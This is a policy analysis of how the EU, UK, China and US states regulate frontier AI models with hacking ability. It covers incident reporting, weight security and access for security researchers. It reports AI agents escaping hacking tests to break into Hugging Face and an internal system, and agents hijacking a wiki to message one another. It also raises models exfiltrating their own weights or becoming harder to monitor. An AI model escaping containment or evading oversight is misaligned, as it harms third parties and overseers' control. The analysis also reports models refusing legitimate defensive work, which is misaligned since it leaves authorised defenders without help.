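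The Commission can also designate models that fall below the threshold. It can apparently do this without evaluating them first, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an article by the law firm CMS. A small model with exceptional hacking skill could therefore come under the act, whereas California would have to change its definition to cover it.

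The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it cause harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks that arise while the company is still developing the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, "without undue delay";
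- keep the model and the hardware it runs on secure.

Only the last duty is purely about cybersecurity. Recital 115, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, mentions leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and attempts to bypass safety measures. The other three duties also cover hacking because an earlier recital names offensive cyber capabilities as a source of systemic risk. Article 55 sets no pass mark for any test and no deadline in days.

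### How the Code of Practice treats cyber offence

Those details come from the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can follow the Code to show that they meet Article 55, although this isn't conclusive proof. Companies that don't sign still have all four duties and must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

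Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, while Meta has not. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the chapter relevant to cybersecurity.

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample document from a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes cyber offence as risks "from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". The word "enabling" makes this broader than the US state definitions. It covers a gang that uses a model's exploit to shut down a power grid, which California's cyberattack item probably doesn't. It still wouldn't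 cover a criminal who uses a model to rob one dentist's office, because that attack isn't large-scale.

A signatory first writes a safety framework that divides each risk into tiers and states the precautions each tier requires. It gives the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. During development it runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. It must complete a full assessment before release and send the AI Office a report on the model. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, assess the model again and decide whether to continue.

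Signatories also recognise that their assessments should include the tools that people may connect to the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. That would be a reason to test a cheap model with a good harness before calling it safe. But the Code doesn't specify how much computing power to assume.

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time. But a signatory still sets its own risk tiers and decides whether a risk is acceptable, much as a large developer does in California. The main difference is that EU officials see the full reasoning before the model goes on sale. Several civil society groups consider that inadequate. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers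 declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

### Securing the weights

Under the Code, each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that states which attackers its defences are meant to stop. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protecting unreleased weights and defending against insiders among the measures that follow from this goal. The Code also treats the model itself as a possible insider, since a capable model might copy its own weights outside the company or sabotage the company's systems.

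The US state laws leave unclear whether "unreleased" weights still need protection once a model goes on sale, but the Code requires protection until the developer either publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. Anthropic therefore has to protect Claude Fable's weights for as long as it keeps them private, even if it sells access to the model.

Under this part of the Code, the only models a developer doesn't have to protect are those less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense, because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But it will be hard to apply to a model that is worse than the free one at most things but better at writing exploits. It will also cover more and more closed models, since the best open-weight models are only months behind.

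### If a model under test breaks into another company

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the Code's deadlines for a first report. They run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of weights | Within 5 days |
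| Death of a person | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Within 15 days |

If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it within five days in the EU but wouldn't have to file an incident report in California, New York or Illinois.

OpenAI found the evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so the deadline for reporting the intrusion would have been 25 July. The first report would have had to cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective steps. A developer that lacks some of these facts can send an incomplete report and note what is missing. It must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator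 Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

The Code might have had some effect even before the intrusion. A signatory must reassess its framework if a near miss suggests that one of its models poses unacceptable risks. The takeover of an internal OpenAI system by the company's own agents in early July looked very much like a near miss, yet OpenAI resumed its hacking tests within days. The Code would have given the AI Office a good reason to ask for a reassessment, but it doesn't require a company to halt its tests in the meantime. It also requires companies to report to the authorities, not to the victim, so Hugging Face might not have learned anything sooner.

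All of this assumes that the AI Act covers models still being tested, which lawyers dispute. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, as well as models built solely for scientific research. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was internal and never released. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* therefore treats the Article 55 duties as starting only when a model reaches the market.

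There are also good arguments that the duties begin before launch. Article 55 mentions risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if the duties began only at launch. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* reads the act as applying from pre-training, the first large stage of training, if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU.

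That reading works better for one of OpenAI's two models than the other. A test version of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two days before the agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems. If OpenAI was selling it in Europe by then, "not yet on the market" is a weak defence. The research model is harder to bring under the act. The Commission would have to argue that a commercial laboratory's internal model doesn't exist solely for science, for example because the company uses it to improve its products. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) identifies four ways the act could cover models used only inside a company, but describes the scientific exception as complex.

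The research exclusion also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions". The act's definition of such testing refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside a laboratory, so the exception probably does not apply, even though an agent loose on the internet is in real-world conditions.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The Article 55 duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year the AI Office held technical discussions with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still calls such discussions the office's first tool of choice. Since 2 August 2026 the office has also been able to demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market.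 Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which is €900 million for a company with sales of €30 billion. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus did not change this timetable. It did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, those with sensitive uses such as screening job applicants, to December 2027. The new date for high-risk systems built into regulated products is August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. When the amendments were still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that this delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The delay is therefore mostly irrelevant to cyber-capable models.

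According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later said they had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the first subject was security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

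OpenAI filed an incident report about a different case, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote some 18,000 posts there, many of them messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after outside researchers had found it. A Commission spokesperson acknowledged the report but wouldn't say when it had arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed "without undue delay". It is also unclear which deadline applied, because the Code's deadlines all depend on some kind of serious breach or serious injury, and in this case the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. A reporting duty is also of limited use if the developer doesn't notice what its agents are doing.

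In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's break-ins, because it judged the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission can fine a company for supplying incomplete information, so answering mostly with public material, as California says OpenAI did, would be risky.

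Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes all this as an investigation, but the Commission has not opened formal proceedings. They could begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources also described a theory that could avoid the dispute over testing, in which the Commission would treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research. It would then be punishing poor risk assessment rather than late reporting, which fits Article 55's wording on development. A court could still decide that the research exclusion defeats this theory too.

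The office has few people for this work. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which wants stricter enforcement, suggests that the office focus its staff on the few companies with the most capable models, starting with cyber risk.

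### The EU's long wait for Mythos

Europe had very little legal leverage when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, four months before the Commission's powers started. *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (Brice and Strupczewski, 2026) reports that by 4 May the company had briefed Commission officials on the model's cyber capabilities, but no European bank had access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model that month.

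The Commission replied that, once its powers began, it would obtain access to Mythos "if needed". Anthropic offered access to ENISA, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Euronews reported on 10 September 2026 that the EU had gained access, in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*.

The powers probably would not have helped in April even if they had existed. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners and was not selling it to the European public. CMS considers whether the act could apply to a model that its developer blocks in the EU but that someone elsewhere uses to hack European systems. It thinks Anthropic could probably have relied on the exclusion for research and testing. Because the act is built around the European market, it has the least power over a model that is kept off that market for being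 dangerous. The US export controls made matters worse in June by requiring Anthropic to get a licence before showing the newer Mythos 5 to EU officials.

The Commission also produced an Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI on 7 July. The Council of the EU acknowledges in its text that most frontier capabilities come from outside the EU. In October, ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre confirmed that they were testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*).

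Testing is probably the most the EU can do about those models. It can require a foreign developer to appoint a representative in Europe and can fine it, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, concludes that the law already mostly covers the risk, and that the AI Office needs to be able to evaluate models' hacking skill itself instead of relying on developers' attestations.

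### The UK tests by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department, and no statute gives it power over developers. It can download open-weight models freely, but it needs developers' permission to test closed ones. The government has signed legally non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer could refuse access, or release a model before the institute had finished testing it, without breaking any AI-specific law.

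Even so, the institute published results on Mythos Preview in April, when the Commission could expect a briefing at most. The institute's evaluators are skilled, and their findings help developers decide what safeguards a model needs, so developers have reason to cooperate as long as the findings aren't too inconvenient. Cooperation would be hardest to sustain if the institute advised against a release that a company badly wanted.

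British rules on AI security are voluntary too. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* proposed a code of practice with baseline security requirements for all AI technologies, and the UK government published the finished code in January 2025. The code covers how companies should protect AI systems from attackers but contains little about models that attack other people.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would be binding, but it isn't aimed at AI developers. As introduced in November 2025, it extends existing security duties to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical. An AI developer could come under it by running a large data centre in Britain, or if a regulator designated it a critical supplier because hospitals relied heavily on its model. The developer would then have to secure its own systems and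 report serious incidents affecting them, with a first notice within 24 hours. It wouldn't have to measure its model's hacking ability. If its agents broke into a British company without disrupting the developer's own services, the bill would probably not require the developer to report the break-in.

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement instead of a domestic law. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The trade publication Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

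The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so the compact could involve the governments of nearly every frontier developer. But it is only a proposal, and G20 statements are usually political commitments that no court can enforce. Governments would also need to define which incidents the promise covers. If they copied the definition in California's law, the Hugging Face intrusion would probably not count. British companies and hospitals would have to rely on the institute's good relations with developers for at least another year while they wait for the compact.

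### China's security duties on AI

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research into algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. The article gives ministries a basis for later rules but doesn't require developers to test or secure anything.

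Because developers run networks, the rest of the law requires them to protect their systems from intrusion, keep logs for at least six months and have a plan for emergencies. The amendments raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for failures with especially serious consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. Separate measures require most network operators to report a serious incident on their networks within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour, compared with five days under the EU Code. But the duty to report depends on whose network was affected. If a Chinese laboratory's agent broke into a bank, the bank would have the clearer duty to report it, as under the US act of 2022.

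China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider whose service could sway public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. "Security" here is largely about content. The national standard for these services lists 31 risks for providers to test, including political subversion, discrimination and infringement of privacy, but not a model's ability to break into computers. A technical document that preceded the standard advised providers to pay attention to models that could write malware or deceive people, but it set no test for either.

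One duty in the Interim Measures is more useful against hackers. A provider that discovers a user doing something illegal with its service must warn the user or restrict the account, keep records and report the matter to the authorities. This would apply if, for example, a Chinese provider discovered a customer asking its chatbot to write an exploit for a bank's payment system. The US state laws don't require providers to report individual criminals.

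The Interim Measures don't cover research and development that a company hasn't offered to the Chinese public. A hacking test like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from would therefore fall outside them if it took place inside a Chinese laboratory. It is less clear how they treat a company that only publishes weights for others to download, since publishing weights is not obviously a service.

China may adopt further rules. The Chinese outlet ifeng reported that on 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards would presumably apply before a model reaches the public, a stage the Interim Measures do not cover. But the agency did not publish a text. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out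 in 2025, so it is reasonable to wait for an actual draft.

### One general law or a separate cyber track?

The EU covers cyber offence in a general AI law, while the US federal government created a separate procedure for it under Executive Order 14409. One advantage of the European design is that if an agent escapes from a hacking test, which is both a loss of control and a cyberattack, the developer reports it once, to an office responsible for both. The American review measures only whether a model can hack. Only state laws and voluntary promises address whether the model will stay where its developer put it.

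The European duties are also public, so a small developer can read what the Code requires of Anthropic and prepare for it. The American framework and its threshold remain secret. The Commission can also compel an answer under a statute written for the purpose, while US officials had to rely on export law for their strongest power.

But the EU's general product law is limited in scope, because its rules depend on whether a company has put a model on the market and whether its work counts as research. Those distinctions suit most products, but a cyber-capable model can hurt people outside the laboratory while it is still being tested. The most serious known intrusions of the summer began in tests. Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem for its assessments, though only for developers that choose to take part.

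Expertise is the other difficulty. The National Security Agency has professional experience of breaking into computers, and the British institute of building test networks, while the AI Office's 38 safety staff have to understand pathogens and manipulation as well as cybersecurity. In 2026, legal power did not bring earlier access to models. The British institute tested Mythos first, although it had no power to demand it. The Commission acquired that power in August and received access around September, after Anthropic had released a newer model of the same class to the public.

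The law still makes a difference. Anthropic wanted the British institute's help with Mythos, but a developer that wants no help, or has something to hide, can decline in the UK. In the EU, it would risk a fine. The EU is partly combining the two designs by having ENISA test models for hacking ability while the AI Office enforces the general law. For that to work, ENISA would need access to a model before its release, and the AI Office would have to be willing to use its powers when a developer refuses.

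## Do the rules get in the way of security research and defence?

Rules on cyber-capable models bind developers, but they can also affect people who use the models to protect computers. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the flaws, and a tester needs many of the same answers from a model as a criminal does. Models already refuse some of these requests, and there is good evidence that this hampers defenders, but much weaker evidence that state AI laws cause the refusals.

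### From a safety framework to a refusal

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* makes the fullest case that the state laws could harm research. Four of the ten bills are now law. None of the ten protects authorised testing with a frontier model, but none puts a duty on security researchers or creates a new offence for them either. Any harm would therefore have to come through the developers, in roughly five steps.

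| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| A large developer must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which include some cyberattacks | Statute: in force in California, enacted in New York and Illinois |
| The developer must follow that framework | Statute, in the same three states |
| It decides to limit the risk by making its models refuse requests about hacking | Inference: no state law requires refusals |
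| Its filters also block work that could never cause a catastrophe | Inference, though studies of refusals support it |
| It refuses ambiguous requests because a refusal is easier to defend to an auditor | Inference about the developer's incentives |

Disclose.io accepts that a penetration test comes nowhere near causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but argues that the rules can still affect such work because developers plan around what a model could do. A request for an exploit looks much the same whether the target is a dentist's office or a power grid, so a filter meant to prevent attacks on the grid will often block a test of the dentist's office too.

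Federal guidance may encourage such filters. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, has drafted voluntary advice on managing the misuse of powerful models (NIST AI 800-1). California requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards, so the advice could gain some legal weight if NIST finishes it. Comments on the second draft closed in March 2025, and NIST had not published a final version by late August 2026. According to Disclose.io, the draft also recommends a safe harbour (protection from penalties) for outsiders who test a model's safety in good faith, and practical help for researchers the developer has vetted.

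Disclose.io concedes that AI laboratories refused hacking requests before legislators drafted any of these bills. Later events don't fit its theory very well either. Anthropic relaxed its restrictions on security work in September and October 2026, months after California's law took effect. A developer can also write an exception for authorised testing into its own framework, and California would then enforce the framework with that exception included. The laws may still make a cautious company more cautious, but nobody has published evidence that a state law caused a refusal.

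There is better evidence that the federal government has hindered defenders. To get Fable back on sale after the June export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security had said that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Other researchers pointed out that Chinese developers and state-backed hackers were unlikely to give up similar tools.

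### How often do models refuse defenders?

Scale Labs studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt therefore came from someone with permission to do the work. Models refused outright 12.2% of the time overall, but the rate varied widely by task.

| Defensive task | Outright refusals |
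|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a prompt contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload". Saying "I'm on the blue team", the usual term for defenders, also made a refusal more likely. That is perverse, although a model can't check the claim and a criminal can make the same one. The study counted refusals but didn't measure how many attacks succeeded because of them. A student could often have rephrased the question, though this would have taken some time.

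In July, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the logs of the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which had been running without the usual commercial safeguards. Every commercial frontier model the staff tried refused, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), because the logs were full of attack code, which the models' safeguards blocked. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

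Hugging Face's business is distributing open-weight models, so it benefits from this account, but the account is specific and matches the pattern in the student competition. Hugging Face also had the hardware and staff to run a large model itself within days of an attack, while a county hospital in the same position would probably have had to wait for a consultant.

Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* concludes that defenders should have a fallback for when a model refuses, and that the organisation using a model should control its safeguards. That control would help a bank with a good security team, but a criminal could also get it by registering a company, so a developer would have to find out who its customer is before handing it over.

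### Access programmes for defenders

Companies have responded by checking users' identities. OpenAI launched its programme on 5 February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less often for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who uses them. The first participants included open-source security teams, vulnerability researchers and large companies, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

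Anthropic publishes more detailed criteria. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the three tiers the company introduced in October. All three include the Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
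| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic's Defense Access programme would probably have covered Hugging Face's log analysis. Individual applicants show a passport or similar document and describe their work, and they may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic normally keeps all participants' data to check for misuse, which may deter researchers with confidential material. It also warns that approved users may still have requests refused.

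Independent testers fare worst because only organisations can get Red Team Access, the tier meant for penetration tests. A freelancer applying as an individual can still check whether a flaw is real. Small firms can qualify with some effort. A recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw, or a recognised testing accreditation, counts as proof. Otherwise, a firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past year. It must also attest to security controls that include background checks and company-controlled devices. Work for clients then needs a separate approval, which takes about another week.

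Foreign defenders can apply too. Anthropic accepts national identity cards and CHECK, a British testing accreditation. But it reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so a French company that tests power grids would have to satisfy American officials as well as Anthropic. The June export controls also cut off foreign nationals, even those Anthropic knew well. American companies have needed the US government's support too. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to another 70 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Lawfare.

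Volunteers who maintain open-source software can get Defense Access if they have a paid account, but their main difficulty is a lack of time and money. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help these volunteers, after $4 million in earlier donations to open-source security groups. The first grants will be few and fairly large, so the lone maintainer of an obscure library may not get much of the money soon.

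The same announcement described a way to help defenders who would never pass the checks or know what to ask. A company can have Mythos scan its code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches, but no one at the company can prompt the model. This restricts the model's output instead of who may use it. It works well for repairs but poorly for penetration testing, where the tester has to try things and react to the results.

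In August, Disclose.io asked developers to write down what "vetted" means, so that people without institutional backing could qualify. Anthropic's October criteria do much of this, but they give freelancers no route to the middle tier. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, which makes that access a precarious basis for a small firm's business.

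### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's advice

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants lawmakers to focus on developers' own conduct. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) advise lawmakers to address risks that recent incidents have demonstrated and to close gaps in existing law. They argue that established practices such as stronger test isolation and better monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face intrusion. In November, EFF (2026) added that developers did not detect most such incidents until long afterwards.

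A law that requires OpenAI to seal its test environments would do little harm to security research, because the burden falls on OpenAI and no one gains a reason to refuse a penetration tester's request. But such a law deals with accidents in the laboratory and would not stop a criminal from asking a commercial model for an exploit. Legislators who also want to prevent that will have to accept some filtering, identity checks, or both.

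### Open weights

When defenders run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider can refuse their requests and no official can switch the model off. A Royal Australian Air Force briefing describes a coalition of 76 companies and a separate alliance of 37 members that are urging the US government to preserve access to such models. According to the briefing, they cite a recent incident in which local models allowed analysis that closed models did not.

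Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity" when he shared an industry letter on the subject, according to SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side*. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run these models, so it benefits when more people use them. Even so, the Hugging Face case supports the claim about defence.

The argument against open release is that a developer can't take it back. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds that traditional safeguards often fail after release. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press)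 notes that users can retrain a model to remove its refusals, sometimes within minutes. Anthropic can close a criminal's Claude account if it learns of the misuse, but the developer of a downloaded model can't cut off a user this way.

Both sides are right about this, because nobody can suddenly cut off a defender's or a criminal's access to an open model they have downloaded. The dispute matters most for models that haven't been released yet. Hugging Face will keep its copy of GLM 5.2 whatever Congress does, and so will everyone else who downloaded it. Older models can also do more than their age suggests. Lawfare reports that Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, hunted for zero-days with older commercial and open-weight models connected to a harness. Withholding a new open model therefore denies attackers and defenders only the capabilities it adds to older ones.

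Tech Policy Press wants the federal review to cover open-weight models even though their safeguards are easy to remove. That makes sense if officials test a version without safeguards, since criminals will use that version. Officials would also need to hear from the people who build such models, but Stan reports that the White House generally left smaller and open-source companies out when it previewed its August framework.

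### One penetration test under two remedies

Suppose a hospital hires a two-person firm to test its network. The contract names ten servers and allows the firm to break into them over a weekend. On Saturday a tester finds an outdated login system and asks a frontier model to write an exploit for a known flaw in it, but the model refuses.

As a first step, Disclose.io proposes that every state copy Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack, which requires unauthorised access. The hospital's test would then clearly fall outside the definition, and the developer would not have to treat such tests as a risk in its framework. That clarification is useful, but the model can still refuse, because the developer's filter responds to the request for an exploit and has no access to the hospital's contract.

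A full safe harbour would forbid developers from treating a security test as misuse, so the tester would be entitled to an answer from the model. No state has enacted one. Disclose.io proposes a weaker clause, which says that the law does not require developers to "restrict, refuse or monitor" good-faith research on systems the user is allowed to test. The model could still refuse under that clause, but the developer could no longer cite the law as the reason.

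| | Authorisation in the definition | Full safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Is the hospital test a cyberattack under the law? | No | Depends on the definition, but the developer may not treat it as misuse |
| May the model refuse? | Yes | No, if the developer can confirm the permission |
| What if the firm's AI agent damages data on an eleventh server? | That access exceeds the permission, so it can count as a cyberattack | The protection stops at the tenth server |
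| What if the tester forged the contract? | The access is unauthorised | The tester has no protection; the law must say whether the developer does |

Forged contracts are the main difficulty with a full safe harbour. If a developer had to answer anyone who produced a signed letter, criminals would forge one. But a developer liable for every forgery would demand so much proof that the tester would not get an answer before the weekend was over. A workable law would probably protect developers that make reasonable checks and let them vet a firm once instead of reading each contract. Anthropic's programme already does something close to this voluntarily, but the law would give firms that met the criteria a right to access.

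Most existing safe harbours protect researchers from being sued. Under the model clause in *Safe Harbor*, a system's owner promises not to sue researchers who follow the owner's policy. HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws, launched a similar promise in January for people who test AI systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Neither requires an AI company to help a security firm test a hospital. The firm's contract with the hospital already makes its access lawful, so it needs a working exploit quickly more than it needs a promise not to sue.

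Researchers who work without a contract need legal protection more, but they have little. The US Justice Department tells prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research, but a defendant can't rely on that policy in court. An exemption from the US ban on bypassing digital locks also covers good-faith research, but it isn't a defence under the hacking laws. Other countries are considering statutory protection, though narrow eligibility rules could leave most researchers without it. *Running With Scissors* (2026) reports that Britain's proposed defence would cover only about 300 of 69,600 researchers.

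## Where do cyber rules and transparency laws overlap or conflict?

A company that sells one model in California, New York and the EU has to follow all of these rules. It usually can, because the duties mostly add to each other rather than conflict. Difficulties arise when federal findings are classified, when one accident starts several reporting deadlines, when a company wants a state to accept its federal compliance, and when a company publishes a promise it made to the White House.

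Suppose a San Francisco developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue has trained a cyber-capable model that exceeds every computing threshold. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice and joined the federal review. It will give the model to 20 American banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and start public sales in the United States and Europe on 15 March.

In April, an agent running on the same model escapes from a hacking test. It breaks into a Dublin company that hosts patient records for a hospital in Buffalo, New York, and the records go offline. The developer finds the intrusion in its logs on 6 April. On 8 April it learns that a patient had a severe reaction to a drug because staff couldn't look up the patient's allergies.

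| Date in 2027 | California and New York | US federal government (voluntary) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 30 January | Publish a safety framework and follow it; file New York's disclosure statement | Ask whether the model is a "covered frontier model" | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing the model will pass 10²⁵ operations; send the AI Office the framework |
| 30 January to 1 March | Nothing new | Give officials up to 30 days' access; choose partners with them | Continue the risk assessment |
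| 1 March: partners get the model | Publish a transparency report | Nothing new | Nothing new, as no partner is European |
| 15 March: public sales begin | Publish a new report only if the model has changed substantially | Nothing new | Have the full assessment finished and the model report with the AI Office |
| 6 April: developer finds the intrusion | No report due | No report due | First report due by 11 April |
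| 8 April: developer learns of the injury | New York report due by 11 April, California report by 23 April; tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the danger is still imminent | No report due | Report on the harm to health due by 23 April |
| Afterwards | Amend the reports if new facts emerge | Nothing required | Update every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

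The transparency report is due on 1 March, two weeks before the public can buy the model, because giving the model to the partners counts as deployment. Giving it to the NSA for evaluation does not count as deployment, but if an agency kept the model after the preview to protect its own networks, the developer would be supplying it for use, and the report might be due earlier.

The federal preview could also delay the launch. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to plan for up to 30 extra days. Neither state has a waiting period, so without the preview the developer could publish its report and release the model on the same day.

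### Publishing a risk assessment when the government's finding is classified

Suppose NSA officials tell the developer on 20 February that its model is far above the secret threshold and that this finding is classified. The developer's own tests also found strong hacking ability, but its staff concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model. The developer now has nine days to finish a public report.

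A developer can publish the results of its own tests. Executive Order 13526, which sets the rules for classifying information, covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Results from tests that a developer runs on its own computers for its own purposes normally fall outside the order. Joint tests, in which company engineers help officials run a classified benchmark, are a harder case because the government could fairly argue that the results were produced for it.

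The states don't clearly require the developer to publish the NSA's finding anyway. The report has to cover only the risk assessments that the developer conducted under its own framework, which would include a government test only if the framework treated it as one. The developer must also describe outside evaluators, but it could probably just state that a federal agency had tested the model.

A developer can remove any classified material from its report. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) lets a developer redact trade secrets, anything that would endanger its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything another law forbids it to publish. New York has the same clause. If merely mentioning an NSA finding would reveal a secret, the usual description of what the developer removed could shrink to almost nothing.

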